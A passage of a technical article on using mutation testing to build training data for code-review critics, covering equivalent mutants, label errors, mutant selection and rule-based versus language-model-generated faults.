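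Ribeiro and colleagues also added mutants that a language model had rewritten with different names and structure but the same fault. This hardly changed the results, which suggests the signal did not depend on those surface details. They conclude that distinguishing a program from a mutated copy is a different skill from judging an independently written program. However, an odd expression can stay odd after a rewrite, as `total = 1` does when `total` is renamed `s`. The models were also small, and a critic that reasons before it answers might do better than a signal read from its hidden states.

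### An experiment to measure it

A full test would train two critics from the same starting model, one on mutants and the other on the same number of real faults. The second critic would show how much improvement was possible. Both would then review three versions of each new program: the reference program, a version with a real fault, and a mutant that fails exactly the same tests as the real fault. Because the two faulty versions fail the same tests, a difference in how often a critic finds the fault would most likely come from differences in their source text. Ojdanic and colleagues found such mutants for most of the real bugs they studied, so a tool that edits source code could probably supply enough.

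The score S could then show whether the critic mainly finds the odd-looking mutants. The researchers should also rewrite all three versions without changing their behaviour, then run the critic on the rewritten versions and again on the originals. The second run on the originals would show how much its answers vary by chance.

| Result of training on mutants | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The critic finds more mutants and more real faults, and still does after rewriting | It has learned something about behaviour |
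| It finds more mutants but no more real faults | It has learned to recognise edits |
| It finds more of both, but not after rewriting | It relies on cues in the text that real faults share |
| It finds more of both and raises more false alarms | It may simply have become more suspicious |

The faults would have to be fairly hard to detect. In Mahmud's main set of 114 designs, 11 of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, which leaves those models almost no room to improve through training.

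## What do equivalent mutants do to the labels?

Equivalent mutants behave just like the reference program, so a pipeline that labels every mutant "faulty" mislabels them. In published counts, under 1% to about 40% of mutants are equivalent, depending largely on the operators and the program. The usual remedy is to keep only killed mutants. This removes most of the wrong labels, but it also discards real faults, mostly the ones hardest to notice.

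### Why no tool can find them all

Equivalence is easy to check when a function has few possible inputs. If it takes two 8-bit numbers, a script can try all 65,536 pairs. But two 32-bit numbers give about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, too many to try, and many functions accept lists or strings of any length. For these functions, a tool has to analyze the code instead, and no method of analysis can decide equivalence for every program.

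*LittleDarwin* (2017), which describes a mutation tool for Java, traces this to the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes. No algorithm can answer that question for every program. A mutant that changes one constant is enough to make the connection:

```python
# Reference program
def f():
    g()
    return 1

# Mutant
def f():
    g()
    return 2
```

Suppose `g` cannot crash but might run forever. If `g` finishes, the two versions return different numbers. If it never finishes, neither version returns anything, so the mutant is equivalent. A tool that could decide equivalence for every mutant could therefore decide whether any given `g` finishes.

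The same limit underlies the 1980 theorem by Budd and colleagues that no tool can automatically generate adequate tests in most languages of interest. Suppose a tool could produce, for any program P, a finite set of tests that distinguishes P from every non-equivalent mutant. Running P and a mutant on those tests would show whether the mutant is equivalent, because only an equivalent mutant would agree with P on all of them. A pipeline can always add more tests, but there is no general way to determine when it has enough.

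### How common they are

Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues made the most careful recent count in *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild* (2024). They used Major to mutate seven open-source Java projects and inspected 1,992 of the mutants by hand. The inspection took more than 160 hours, or about five minutes per mutant. They estimate that between 1.84% and 5.24% of a project's mutants are equivalent, with a median of 2.97%.

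Other counts differ widely. *Detecting Trivial Mutant Equivalences via Compiler Optimisations* (Kintis, Papadakis and colleagues, 2017) uses 1,542 hand-checked mutants of eight Java methods, of which 196 (12.7%) were equivalent. The share ranged from 9.6% to 20.3% between methods. *Using Constraints for Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2012) reports about 40% for tcas, a small aircraft collision-avoidance program. *On the Use of Large Language Models in Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports only 0.59% for Major and 1.2% for mutants written by GPT-4o. Another version of the same comparison, cited earlier, gave 2.0% and 3.1% respectively.

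Much of the variation comes from the operators. One old operator replaces an expression with its absolute value, which changes nothing if the expression is never negative, as with the length of a list. Kushigian and colleagues note that modern tools have dropped it. Another operator, from muJava, the tool Kintis and colleagues used, inserts `++` or `--` next to a variable. In Java, `return total++;` adds 1 to `total` but returns the old value. If `total` is a local variable, nothing can read the new value.

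The same operator can also change a program's behaviour in one place but not in another. Replacing `!=` with `<` in a loop condition has no effect if the counter goes up by one from 0 to a fixed length, but it does if the counter goes down. *Inferring Mutant Utility from Program Context* (Just, Kurtz and Ammann, 2017) stresses that how useful an operator's mutants are varies greatly between programs, so a fixed list of good operators cannot solve the problem.

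Kushigian and colleagues also recorded why each of their 215 equivalent mutants had no effect:

| Reason | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The program never reaches the altered code | 2% | A changed line under `if DEBUG:`, where `DEBUG` is always false |
| The altered code runs but leaves the program's state unchanged | 67% | `!=` becomes `<` in the loop described above |
| The state changes, but the output does not | 31% | `code = 0` becomes `code = 1`, and the next line overwrites `code` |

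The definition of an equivalent mutant ignores speed, so a mutant that takes ten times as long can still count as equivalent. This suits testers but can mislead someone training a critic. Görz and colleagues give the example of a function that checks for a stored result before computing a new one. A mutant without that check returns the same answers, but a reviewer could reasonably object to it. Labelling such a mutant "correct" would teach a critic not to flag wasted computation.

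### Ways to detect them

*Trivial compiler equivalence* compiles the original program and the mutant and compares the compiled code. If it is identical, the programs must behave identically. An optimising compiler helps because it often turns different source code into the same compiled code. For example, it reduces both `2 * 2` and `2 + 2` to 4. Kintis and colleagues found that this method caught about 30% of the known equivalent mutants in C programs and 54% of those in Java programs.

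Kushigian and colleagues found that the method caught a much smaller share of the equivalent mutants in their Java set, 3.3% with the ordinary compiler and 5.1% with an additional optimiser called Soot. The two studies used different mutation operators, which probably explains much of the gap, since an optimiser can easily remove a useless increment. The lower figures are probably the better guide for critics trained on Python, because Python's standard compiler does little optimisation. It also encodes `<` and `<=` differently, so the method would miss even the equivalent mutant of `min`.

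Ten rules that Kushigian and colleagues wrote for common patterns did better in the same study, catching 29% of the equivalent mutants. One rule treats `length > 0` and `length != 0` as equivalent because a length is never negative. Another looks for starting values that the program always overwrites. On a larger set of 1.2 million mutants, the rules took about half a second for each equivalent mutant they found, while the comparison with Soot took 83 minutes for each one it found.

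Constraint-based methods translate the two programs into formulas and ask a solver for an input on which they differ. For `min` and its less-than-or-equal mutant, the solver looks for numbers a and b such that

$$(a < b) \neq (a \le b) \quad\text{and}\quad a \neq b$$

The first part holds only when a equals b, so no pair satisfies both parts, and the mutant is equivalent. Symbolic methods work similarly, running a program on symbols instead of numbers to collect the conditions for each path through the code. Loops are difficult for both methods because a solver usually considers only a limited number of passes. A difference may exist beyond that limit even if the solver finds none within it.

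Kintis and colleagues consider these methods hard to scale. One early version was tested on programs of at most 29 lines, and the programs in *Using Constraints for Equivalent Mutant Detection* had between 13 and somewhat over 380 lines. This is a serious limit for testing a large project, but it matters much less for critics, which are often trained on short functions. When the solver finds an input on which the original program and the mutant behave differently, that input kills the mutant, so a surviving mutant that might have been equivalent becomes a labelled example with a failing test.

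Language models are the newest option. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, tested 13 of them on 3,302 Java mutants and 1,088 C mutants, each paired with its original. They trained on half the pairs and tested on the rest. Their scores are averages over equivalent and non-equivalent mutants, but the underlying counts can be worked out from the averages and the size of the test set. For Java they are:

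| Method | Equivalent mutants caught (of 249) | Other mutants wrongly called equivalent (of 1,401) |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler comparison with Soot | 68 (27%) | 332 (24%) |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier, an older machine-learning method | 105 (42%) | 56 (4%) |
| GPT-4, asked directly | 23 (9%) | 24 (2%) |
| UniXCoder, a small code model, after training on the task | 160 (64%) | 9 (0.6%) |

The 332 errors for compiler comparison presumably come from pairs that failed to compile, which Shu and colleagues counted as wrong answers. Programs that behave differently should not otherwise be mistaken for equivalent, because they should not compile to identical code. In C, the best trained model caught 438 of 453 equivalent mutants, while the averages imply that compiler comparison caught none. Kintis and colleagues had found that it catches about 30%, so the C results understate what compiler comparison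 can do.

UniXCoder's result is impressive for a model with only 110 million parameters, but it may not hold for new code. The team split the pairs at random, and the Java pairs come from 19 programs, so the model had probably trained on other mutants of the programs in the test set. GPT-4's result is out of date. The team used a 2023 version and asked for a plain yes or no, and a current model that reasons before answering would probably do much better.

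Shu and colleagues also examined 129 mistakes the model made. In 37, it misjudged a side effect, usually of `++` or `--`. In 33, it misjudged which values two comparison operators have in common, and in 32, it overlooked a restriction that earlier lines had placed on a variable. A critic has to reason about the same things when it reviews code, so if one model cleans the labels for another, both may fail on the same programs.

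People also misjudge whether mutants are equivalent. Kintis and colleagues cite a 1980 study in which testers classified mutants correctly about 80% of the time. In 12% of cases they mistook an equivalent mutant for one that a test could kill, and in 8% they mistook a mutant that a test could kill for an equivalent one.

### Counting the wrong labels

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 mutants, of which 100 are equivalent and 900 are faulty. The tests kill 700 of the faulty ones, and the other 300 mutants survive. Someone now labels mutants "faulty" and uses them to test a perfect critic, one that reports a fault exactly when there is one:

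| Mutants used | Number | Equivalent | Wrong labels | Score of a perfect critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 90% |
| Killed | 700 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Surviving | 300 | 100 | 33% | 67% |

The killed set has no equivalent mutants if the tests are deterministic, meaning they always give the same result on the same program. A critic that calls every program faulty would score 100% on all three sets, beating the perfect critic on the first and last.

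The surviving set is the worst because equivalent mutants always end up there. If e is the share of all mutants that are equivalent and k the share that the tests kill, the share of survivors that are equivalent is

$$\frac{e}{1-k}$$

Here, equivalent mutants make up 0.1/0.3, or one third, of the survivors. Better tests raise that share because they kill more of the faulty mutants but can't kill equivalent ones. If they killed all 900 faulty mutants, every survivor would be equivalent.

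The estimates by Kushigian and colleagues for real projects show the same effect. The last column of this table follows from their other figures:

| Project | Mutants killed | Equivalent, among all mutants | Equivalent, among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart | 28% | 3.0% | 4% |
| Csv | 76% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Gson | 69% | 5.2% | 17% |
| Lang | 80% | 3.7% | 18% |

Chart and Lang have similar rates of equivalent mutants overall, but a surviving mutant from Lang is more than four times as likely to be equivalent as one from Chart, mainly because Lang's tests kill far more of the non-equivalent mutants.

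In training, labelling an equivalent mutant as faulty rewards the critic for claiming a fault that doesn't exist and lowers its reward for correctly saying there is none. The reference program is usually in the training data too, labelled "correct", so the critic sees two programs with the same behaviour and opposite labels. For `min`, it would have to learn that `a < b` is right and `a <= b` is wrong, which it can only do by learning which version looks edited.

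The effect also depends on how the reward weighs missed faults against false alarms. Suppose the training data contains the 300 survivors, all labelled "faulty", and 300 copies of reference programs, labelled "correct". Of the 400 programs that are actually correct, 100 are labelled "faulty". Even if a critic can identify correct programs perfectly, if it cannot recognise edits, the label for a correct program will be "faulty" 25% of the time. If the reward penalises both mistakes equally, "correct" is still the better answer for these programs. If the penalty for a missed fault is more than three times the penalty for a false alarm, answering "faulty" gives a higher expected reward.

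Equivalent mutants do more harm when the labels are written critiques, because a person or model has to invent a failure that does not exist. Bottman and Oblomkov prevent this by requiring a failing input, since no input can make an equivalent mutant fail. But if such a mutant got into their training data, the critic would get no credit for either answer.

Filtering the survivors with a classifier removes only some of the wrong labels. At the rates calculated for UniXCoder, a filter would remove 64 of the 100 equivalent mutants and about 1 of the 200 faulty ones. That leaves 235 mutants, of which 36 (15%) still have the wrong label. The real share is probably higher, because mutants that survive a good test suite tend to be harder to judge than average.

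### What the killed-only filter throws away

Most pipelines avoid the problem by discarding every mutant that survives the tests, usually because there are too many mutants to check by hand. *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing* (2021), for example, used three mutation tools and removed every mutant whose output matched the original program's on the study's tests.

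In the invented example, this choice discards 200 of the 900 faulty mutants to get rid of 100 equivalent ones. The discarded faults are not a random sample. Suppose a mutant gives the wrong answer on a share q of all inputs, and the tests are t inputs drawn at random. The chance that at least one test kills it is

$$1 - (1-q)^t$$

| Share of inputs on which the mutant fails | 3 tests | 30 tests | 300 tests |
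|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 27% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

With three tests, the filter keeps most mutants that fail on half of all inputs and almost none that fail on one in a hundred. The leap-year function without the century rule is wrong for 3 years out of 400, so a handful of ordinary test years would probably miss the fault. A reviewer could easily miss it too, and a critic would be most useful on this kind of fault. Real tests are not random, and a tester who thinks to try 1900 will catch it, but weak test suites tend to lack such cases.

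Discarding every mutant that survives testing can remove many real faults. Görz and colleagues examined 100 mutants that had survived a day of fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs, usually to find crashes. Of these, 11 were equivalent, 5 could have led to crashes, and 84 changed the program's behaviour in ways that a check for crashes was unlikely to detect. Discarding all 100 would therefore have removed 89 real faults. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, extra tests aimed at the surviving mutants killed 78% of them on average. If those tests were reliable, at least that share of the original survivors was not equivalent.

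It is therefore worth trying to kill the surviving mutants before discarding them. This is easier for someone making training data than for an ordinary tester, because the reference program supplies the expected answers. A script can compare the results of a short function and its mutant on 10,000 generated inputs, which will almost certainly expose a mutant that fails on one input in a thousand. The inputs must be valid for the task and varied enough to include cases such as two equal numbers, which random generation would rarely produce.

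Mutants that survive even this should probably stay out of the training data. Labelling them "correct" instead of "faulty" would not be safe either. In the invented example, that label would be wrong for two thirds of the mutants that survive before any extra tests are run.

### When the reference program is wrong

All of this assumes that the reference program is correct. Testing researchers have a related *clean program assumption*. They often measure tests on a corrected version of a program and assume that the results also hold for the faulty version that a tester would really have. Chekam and colleagues questioned this in 2017. For a critic's training data, the danger is more direct, because a fault in the reference program can reverse the labels:

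```python
# Task: return whether a person is old enough to vote (18 or over)

# Reference program, labelled "correct"
def can_vote(age):
    return age > 18

# Mutant, labelled "faulty"
def can_vote(age):
    return age >= 18
```

If the tests use only the ages 10 and 30, both versions pass, and the killed-only filter discards the mutant. The reference program stays in the data with the wrong label. If the script then compares the two versions on generated inputs, the age 18 kills the mutant. The mutant is correct, but the record labels it "faulty" and lists a faulty edit as its fix. A critic that understands the task judges both programs correctly and loses reward for both. Generated inputs are therefore risky unless the reference program has already passed thorough tests whose expected answers come from the task.

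If the reference program has a fault elsewhere, each mutant contains that fault as well as the planted one, and a critic's report of the original fault may be counted as a false alarm. Bottman and Oblomkov's data has one copy of the reference program, labeled "correct", for each of its mutants, so a single faulty reference program would have added about ten wrong labels.

Reference programs take less work to check than mutants because there are fewer of them. Dataset builders can write extra tests from the task description, or compare the reference program with several independently written solutions and examine any disagreements. If a critic keeps reporting the same fault in a program labeled correct, the program is worth inspecting.

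### Flaky tests

A *flaky* test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Its result may depend on the time of day, a network connection or the order in which parallel tasks finish. When a flaky test fails on an equivalent mutant, the mutant enters the killed set with a wrong label.

Suppose the test suite in the invented example fails by chance in 2% of runs. About 2 of the 100 equivalent mutants and 4 of the 200 faulty survivors would then count as killed. The faulty survivors would get the right label but a misleading failing test. Six bad records among about 700 are tolerable for most purposes, but the number grows quickly with flakier tests. Time limits can also make a harmless mutant count as killed, because its tests may not finish in time on a slow or busy machine.

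The remedy is to repeat the failing test several times on both versions and keep the mutant only if the test always fails on the mutant and always passes on the reference program. This adds little running time because the script repeats only the tests that failed. It also discards some real faults that appear only occasionally, such as timing errors in parallel tasks, so a critic meant to find those faults would need examples from another source.

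### Changes that break no requirement

Even reliable tests and a correct reference program can give a mutant the wrong label, because a mutant can change a program's behaviour and still do what the task asks:

```python
# Task: return the position of a largest number in a non-empty list

# Reference program
def find_largest(values):
    best = 0
    for i in range(1, len(values)):
        if values[i] > values[best]:
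            best = i
    return best

# Mutant: greater-than becomes greater-than-or-equal
def find_largest(values):
    best = 0
    for i in range(1, len(values)):
        if values[i] >= values[best]:
            best = i
    return best
```

For the list 7, 7, the reference program returns position 0 and the mutant returns position 1. The mutant is not equivalent, and a test that requires 0 will kill it. But the task asks for the position of *a* largest number, so both answers are acceptable. A critic that correctly reports no fault will lose reward because the mutant is labelled faulty.

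The same thing happens when a task leaves the order of results open, when a test checks the exact wording of an error message, or when the task rules out a generated input. If the task requires a non-empty list, for example, it doesn't matter what either version does with an empty one. These labels are hard to clean automatically, because an equivalence check compares a mutant with the reference program and doesn't test whether the mutant meets the task.

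A person or a model can check whether the task description alone determines the answer that the failing test expects. If it doesn't, they can drop the mutant or make the task more precise. Changing the task above to "return the position of the first largest number" would make the mutant a real fault and its label correct.

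## Which mutants are worth keeping?

The mutants most worth keeping have faults that the critic sometimes misses and that resemble programmers' mistakes. Most generated mutants fit this description poorly. Many are too easy to catch or repeat what others show, and a few operators often produce most of them. Testers have worked for decades on reducing the number of mutants, mainly to save computing time, but their methods only partly suit critics.

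### Trivial and redundant mutants

A mutant is *trivial* if almost any test kills it. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, ran the Python tool mutmut on the 164 short problems in HumanEval. The basic tests, which average fewer than eight per problem, killed 1,473 (83%) of the 1,778 mutants that ran properly. On MBPP, about three tests per problem killed 79%.

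A mutant can also be *redundant*, meaning that any test set that kills the other mutants will kill it too. The idea behind this is *subsumption*. Let K(A) be the set of tests that kill mutant A. Then A subsumes B if

$$K(A) \neq \varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad K(A) \subseteq K(B)$$

Every test that kills A also kills B, so a tester who has killed A learns nothing more from B. Take a correct version of the voting-age function, which returns `age >= 18`. Here are seven mutants of that condition and three tests:

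| Mutant | Age 17 | Age 18 | Age 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `age > 18` | | killed | |
| `age == 18` | | | killed |
| `True` | killed | | |
| `age != 18` | killed | killed | |
| `age <= 18` | killed | | killed |
| `False` | | killed | killed |
| `age < 18` | killed | killed | killed |

To kill `age > 18`, `age == 18` and `True`, the tests must include an age of 18, a higher age and a lower age, and any tests that do so kill all seven mutants. The other four mutants are therefore redundant, and they distort the mutation score. A single test with age 30 kills four of the seven mutants (57%) but only one of the three that aren't redundant (33%).

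Weaker tests make subsumption easy to misjudge. If the tests used only the ages 17 and 30, `True` and `age != 18` would fail the same test and look interchangeable.

Whether a mutant is redundant also depends on its use. Wang and colleagues point out that two mutants that fail the same tests may be redundant for someone improving tests, but not for methods that locate faults by averaging scores over all the mutants of a statement. They aren't necessarily redundant for a critic either, since their code can look quite different. A mutant that is trivial to kill with tests also isn't necessarily trivial for a reader to spot. Every test kills `age < 18`, but it looks like ordinary code and is easy to type by mistake. `True` is harder to kill, but hardly any reviewer would overlook a function that lets everyone vote.

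### Choosing operators in advance

To find out which mutants subsume which, a tool has to make them all and run every test on each. *Selective mutation* saves this work by leaving out some of the operators from the start. If O is the full set of operators, a smaller set S is *sufficient* if, for any test set T,

$$ms_S(P,T) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; ms_O(P,T) \approx 1$$

where the subscript shows which operators' mutants count towards the mutation score.

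In 1996, Offutt and colleagues looked for a small subset of Mothra's 22 mutation operators that could be used in place of the full set, and they settled on five. Three replace arithmetic, relational and logical operators, one inserts absolute values, and one inserts unary operators such as a minus sign. Tests that killed every non-equivalent mutant from these five killed more than 99% of those from all 22.

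That is a strong result about tests, but it doesn't show that the other 17 operators are useless for a critic. A tester can drop them because tests written for the five also kill the other operators' mutants. A critic that has learned to spot a wrong comparison may still overlook a wrong variable. The five leave out variable replacement, the only classic family that looked common in the real fixes studied by Gopinath and colleagues. They also leave out deletion, although an operator that removes blocks of statements produced most of the coupled mutants at Google. Some real faults are not coupled to any mutant, which Tip and colleagues attribute to the limited set of operators in use. Narrowing that set further for a critic therefore seems like a mistake.

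### When one operator dominates

Most tools apply each operator wherever it fits, so an operator's share of the mutants depends on how many edits it allows. There are only a few alternatives to `+=`, but a returned value can be replaced with any variable, method call or constant of a compatible type, and there can easily be dozens of those.

Gay and Salahirad give counts for 31 operators, along with the median of their 0-to-10 score for how closely a mutant's test failures match those of the real fault:

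| Operator | Mutants | Share | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a returned value with a variable, method call or constant | 18,679 | 58.4% | 3 |
| The same, without constants | 3,706 | 11.6% | 6 |
| Replace a relational operator | 1,116 | 3.5% | 4 |
| Change a constant | 596 | 1.9% | 4 |
| Insert a conditional operator, such as a negation | 329 | 1.0% | 6 |
| Replace a short-cut assignment, such as `+=` | 18 | 0.06% | 10 |
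| Call a different setter method | 2 | 0.01% | 10 |

About 70% of the 32,002 mutants change what a function returns. A critic trained on a random sample of them would mostly practice checking `return` statements and would rarely see a wrong `+=`. However, the high scores at the bottom of the table rest on little evidence, because all 18 assignment mutants come from one mathematical library and both setter mutants come from a single bug.

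Gay and Salahirad suggest keeping only the operators whose past mutants were well coupled to real faults. Requiring a median score of at least 4 leaves 11 of the 31 operators and reduces the number of mutants by 81.48%, to 5,926. About three quarters of the remaining mutants fail at least one test, compared with 61% of the full set. They calculated the reduction on the same mutants they had used to score the operators, so it doesn't show how well the choice would work on a new project.

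Most of the reduction comes from dropping the largest operator. The filter also makes the imbalance slightly worse, because the second-largest operator now accounts for 3,706 of the 5,926 mutants, or 63%. The imbalance may not matter to a tester who wants fewer mutants to run, but training data needs a further step to correct it.

One option is to reweight the mutants by operator. Let q be an operator's share of the mutants and p the share it should have in training. Each of its mutants gets the weight

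$$w = \frac{p}{q}$$

which can set how often the mutant appears or how much it counts when it does. Here are the weights for the four largest operators that passed the filter, if each is to have a quarter of the training data:

| Operator | Mutants | Share q | Weight for p = 25% | Share by square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a returned value | 3,706 | 64.5% | 0.39 | 44.5% |
| Replace a relational operator | 1,116 | 19.4% | 1.29 | 24.4% |
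| Change a constant | 596 | 10.4% | 2.41 | 17.8% |
| Insert a conditional operator | 329 | 5.7% | 4.37 | 13.3% |

With equal shares, one mutant from the smallest group counts about 11 times as much as one from the largest. In the last column, each operator's share is proportional to the square root of its count, which narrows this gap.

Large weights are risky when an operator has few mutants. If the setter operator were added to these four with an equal share, each of its two mutants would make up 10% of the training data, and a critic could memorise them. Searching more programs for places where the rare operators apply would be better, since the extra mutants take almost no effort to generate.

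Equal shares are also arbitrary. Where there are records of real bugs, the shares could match how common each kind of bug is, as in LogMorph, a tool that imitates students' mistakes in Prolog. Arithmetic and comparison errors made up about a tenth of the bugs that maintainers fixed in the collection by Paina and colleagues, so the operators that produce them might get about a tenth of the training data. Changing the shares can't add kinds of bugs that none of the operators can produce.

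### Combining mutations

Combining several small mutants can produce a harder one, but most combinations are easier to catch than their parts. If two independent mutations each cause failures on 10% of inputs and neither hides the other, together they cause failures on 19%. A combination is harder to catch than its parts only when they interact, and even among the strongly connected places studied by Oh and colleagues, only about 2.5% of pairs did so.

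Wang and colleagues asked language models directly for higher-order mutants. With GPT-4o, the share of mutants that failed at least one of the tests that expose the real bug rose from 37.9% for first-order mutants to 50.7% for higher-order ones, and DeepSeek-V3 gave almost the same figures. Higher-order mutants compiled less often than first-order ones (70.2% compared with 82.1% for GPT-4o).

The team conclude that higher-order mutants are closer to real bugs. This isn't convincing, because a mutant that breaks more of a program will fail more tests of every kind, including the ones that expose the real bug. A measure that also accounts for the other failing tests showed no improvement for GPT-4o and a slight decline for DeepSeek-V3.

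Higher-order mutants also complicate a critic's labels. If a function has faults on two lines and the critique mentions one, the grader has to decide how much credit to give.

### Tailoring operators to real bugs

A project's own code and history can suggest mutations that a general tool wouldn't make. For example, if programmers on a project have confused `user_id` with `account_id` before, an operator can make the same swap elsewhere. *Tailored Mutants Fit Bugs Better* built operators of this kind for names and constants. These operators produced mutants coupled to 14% more of the real faults than traditional operators did, but quadrupled the number of mutants.

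LEAM, another tool, learns its edits from real bugs and their fixes on GitHub. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, tests that expose the real bug killed at least one LEAM mutant for 63.9% of bugs, compared with 66.9% for Major's fixed rules. Fewer than half of LEAM's mutants compiled, so learning from other projects' bugs brought no clear advantage here.

### Placing faults where a model attends least

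BugFarm, the prompting tool mentioned earlier, makes bugs that are hard for a particular model to detect. Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs*, start from the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the way the model represents the code. The tool works in four steps:

1. It averages the weights over the model's layers and attention heads to get one number per token, and marks the 10% of tokens with the lowest numbers.
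2. It uses the marked tokens, adjusting for the length of each statement, to select the tenth of the statements that receive the least attention.
3. It asks GPT-3.5 for up to three buggy versions of the function that change only those statements.
4. It discards any version that has invalid syntax or whose changed statements now attract more attention.

The team trained small bug detectors on mutants from LEAM or µBERT, then tested them on mutants from the other two tools. The extra difficulty of detecting BugFarm's mutants varied widely. One detector trained on LEAM's mutants missed 58.5% of BugFarm's and 41.7% of µBERT's. Another, trained on µBERT's, missed 40.8% of BugFarm's and 39.5% of LEAM's. Detectors trained on real bugs missed slightly more of BugFarm's mutants, but their accuracy was only 49% to 58%, so they were close to guessing on every tool's mutants. A repair model fixed 28%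 of BugFarm's mutants, compared with 36% of LEAM's and 49% of µBERT's. The experiments included no rule-based tool.

Ibrahimzada and colleagues recommend these bugs only for evaluation. They argue that training on examples that a model represents almost like correct code can't improve its performance on similar code and may harm it elsewhere. They didn't test this, and in the same paper they also expect people to use the bugs for training. The argument is worth testing, since the faults a critic currently overlooks seem to be the ones it most needs training on.

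A bug can be hard to detect without being realistic. When Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues (2025) presented the work at a conference, they still listed closeness to real bugs as something to measure in future.

### Showing the model the tests

A language model can also write mutants that target gaps in a set of tests. Suppose the tests for `is_leap` use only 2023 and 2024. A model that is given these tests may remove the century rule, since neither year is a century year. The mutant passes both tests but gives the wrong answer for 1900.

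Kiele and colleagues tested this approach with five models. Each model received the task, a correct solution and the basic tests, with instructions to write a subtle bug that passes those tests but fails on other valid inputs. A much larger hidden set of tests then checked the result. The team gave each model one attempt per problem and compared it with the same model without the tests, and with mutmut. The table gives the results on HumanEval for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the five models:

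| Outcome | Model with tests | Model without tests | mutmut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid (does not run or times out) | 7 | 0 | 1,063 |
| Fails a basic test | 4 | 143 | 1,473 |
| Passes the basic tests, fails a hidden one | 144 | 20 | 126 |
| Passes all tests | 9 | 1 | 179 |
| Total | 164 | 164 | 2,841 |

The success rates are the third row divided by the total: 87.8%, 12.2% and 4.4%. The comparison between the two prompts is fair, and showing the tests makes a large difference. The comparison with mutmut needs more care, because mutmut makes every mutant its rules allow, about 17 per problem, and the 4.4% counts all of them, including the invalid ones. Without those, its rate is 7.1%. Mutmut produced 126 useful mutants and Gemini produced 144. On MBPP the gap was wider, with 195 from mutmut and 299 from Gemini.

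The success rate matters if people have to inspect the mutants, but much less if a script discards the failures. Even so, the rule-based tool mutmut was slower in this experiment than GPT 5.1 Codex Mini, a cheaper model with a success rate of 81.1%. Including test time, mutmut took 54 seconds for each useful HumanEval mutant and the model took 37. The weakest model, GPT 4.1 Mini, succeeded on only 31.7% of the problems, so the LLM method depends heavily on the choice of model.

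The models' useful mutants weren't clearly subtler than mutmut's. When the prompt included the tests, they typically failed 10% to 30% of the hidden tests, and Kiele and colleagues found no clear difference between the methods. The models got better at avoiding particular tests, which doesn't necessarily make a fault harder for a reader to find.

Some mutants passed the hidden tests as well. One of the researchers examined all 65 of these from Gemini's two benchmarks and judged 49 to be real faults that the hidden tests had missed, 9 to be equivalent and 7 to be ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, the task was to merge three dictionaries, with no rule for which value to keep when a key appears twice. A model that searches for untested behaviour will also find behaviour that the task leaves open, so these mutants need the check for broken requirements described in the previous section.

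A model can also learn about the tests from its failures. When Kiele and colleagues told Gemini which input had exposed its mutant and allowed up to three attempts, its success rate rose to 83.5% without the tests in the prompt and reached 98.2% with them. The instruction to evade the tests probably matters too. When Wang and colleagues added tests to a prompt as background information, without asking the model to evade them, their results became slightly worse.

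### Rules or models?

The comparison by Wang and colleagues is the broadest evidence on whether rules or language models make better faults. The table compares Major, two language models given the same prompt, and BugFarm. Similarity is the score from 0 to 1 that Ojdanic and colleagues used to compare failing tests, here averaged over each bug's mutants and then over the bugs.

| | Major | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | BugFarm with GPT-4o |
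|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real bugs matched by at least one mutant | 66.9% | 89.9% | 91.1% | 58.6% |
| Average similarity to the real bug | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Mutants that fail a test exposing the real bug | 38.9% | 50.6% | 50.8% | 47.9% |
| Mutants that do not compile | 2.4% | 23.6% | 22.4% | 25.9% |
| Duplicates | 0% | 7.8% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Equivalent mutants in a sample of 96 | 2 | 3 | 3–6 | 3 |
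| Seconds per mutant | 0.08 | 1.31 | 2.57 | 5.35 |

The sample contained 6 equivalent mutants from DeepSeek-V3 with this prompt and 3 with the prompt from LLMorpheus, so the table gives a range. With so few cases, the differences in that row mean little. Compile failures and duplicates are drawbacks of the models, but a script can remove both.

The models' mutants are closer to real bugs than Major's on all three measures. The number of mutants doesn't explain the gap, because when the team limited every tool to 11,397, DeepSeek-V3 still matched 89.2% of the bugs and Major 68.8%. (Major matched fewer bugs with all its mutants, which would be impossible if the 11,397 were a plain subset, so the two sets of results can't be fully comparable.) Memorisation doesn't explain the gap either. On 246 bugs from programming contests held after GPT-4o's training data ends, GPT-4o matched 85% and Major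 56%. However, all the tools mutated only code within a few lines of the real bug, which made it easier to match.

BugFarm's mutants are less similar to real bugs than Major's on the first two measures, although they more often fail a test that exposes the real bug. Hiding faults from one model therefore seems to have made the mutants somewhat less realistic.

Rules still have some advantages as a source of faults. On the contest bugs, Major reproduced the exact faulty code 92 times and GPT-4o only 25 times, perhaps because contest programmers make many small slips. Deletions made up 15.3% of Major's mutants but only 2.1% of GPT-4o's, and deletion is the main way to imitate a missing check. The models don't always produce natural-looking code either. They most often introduced a fixed value, such as `true` in place of a comparison, and a critic can spot that kind of edit without understanding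 the program.

Major's surviving mutants may also be subtler than GPT-4o's. Wang and colleagues examined samples of survivors and excluded the equivalent ones. Tests had run the altered code in 54% of Major's remaining survivors and 37% of GPT-4o's. The others survived only because no test reached them, so their survival is not evidence of how hard they are to notice.

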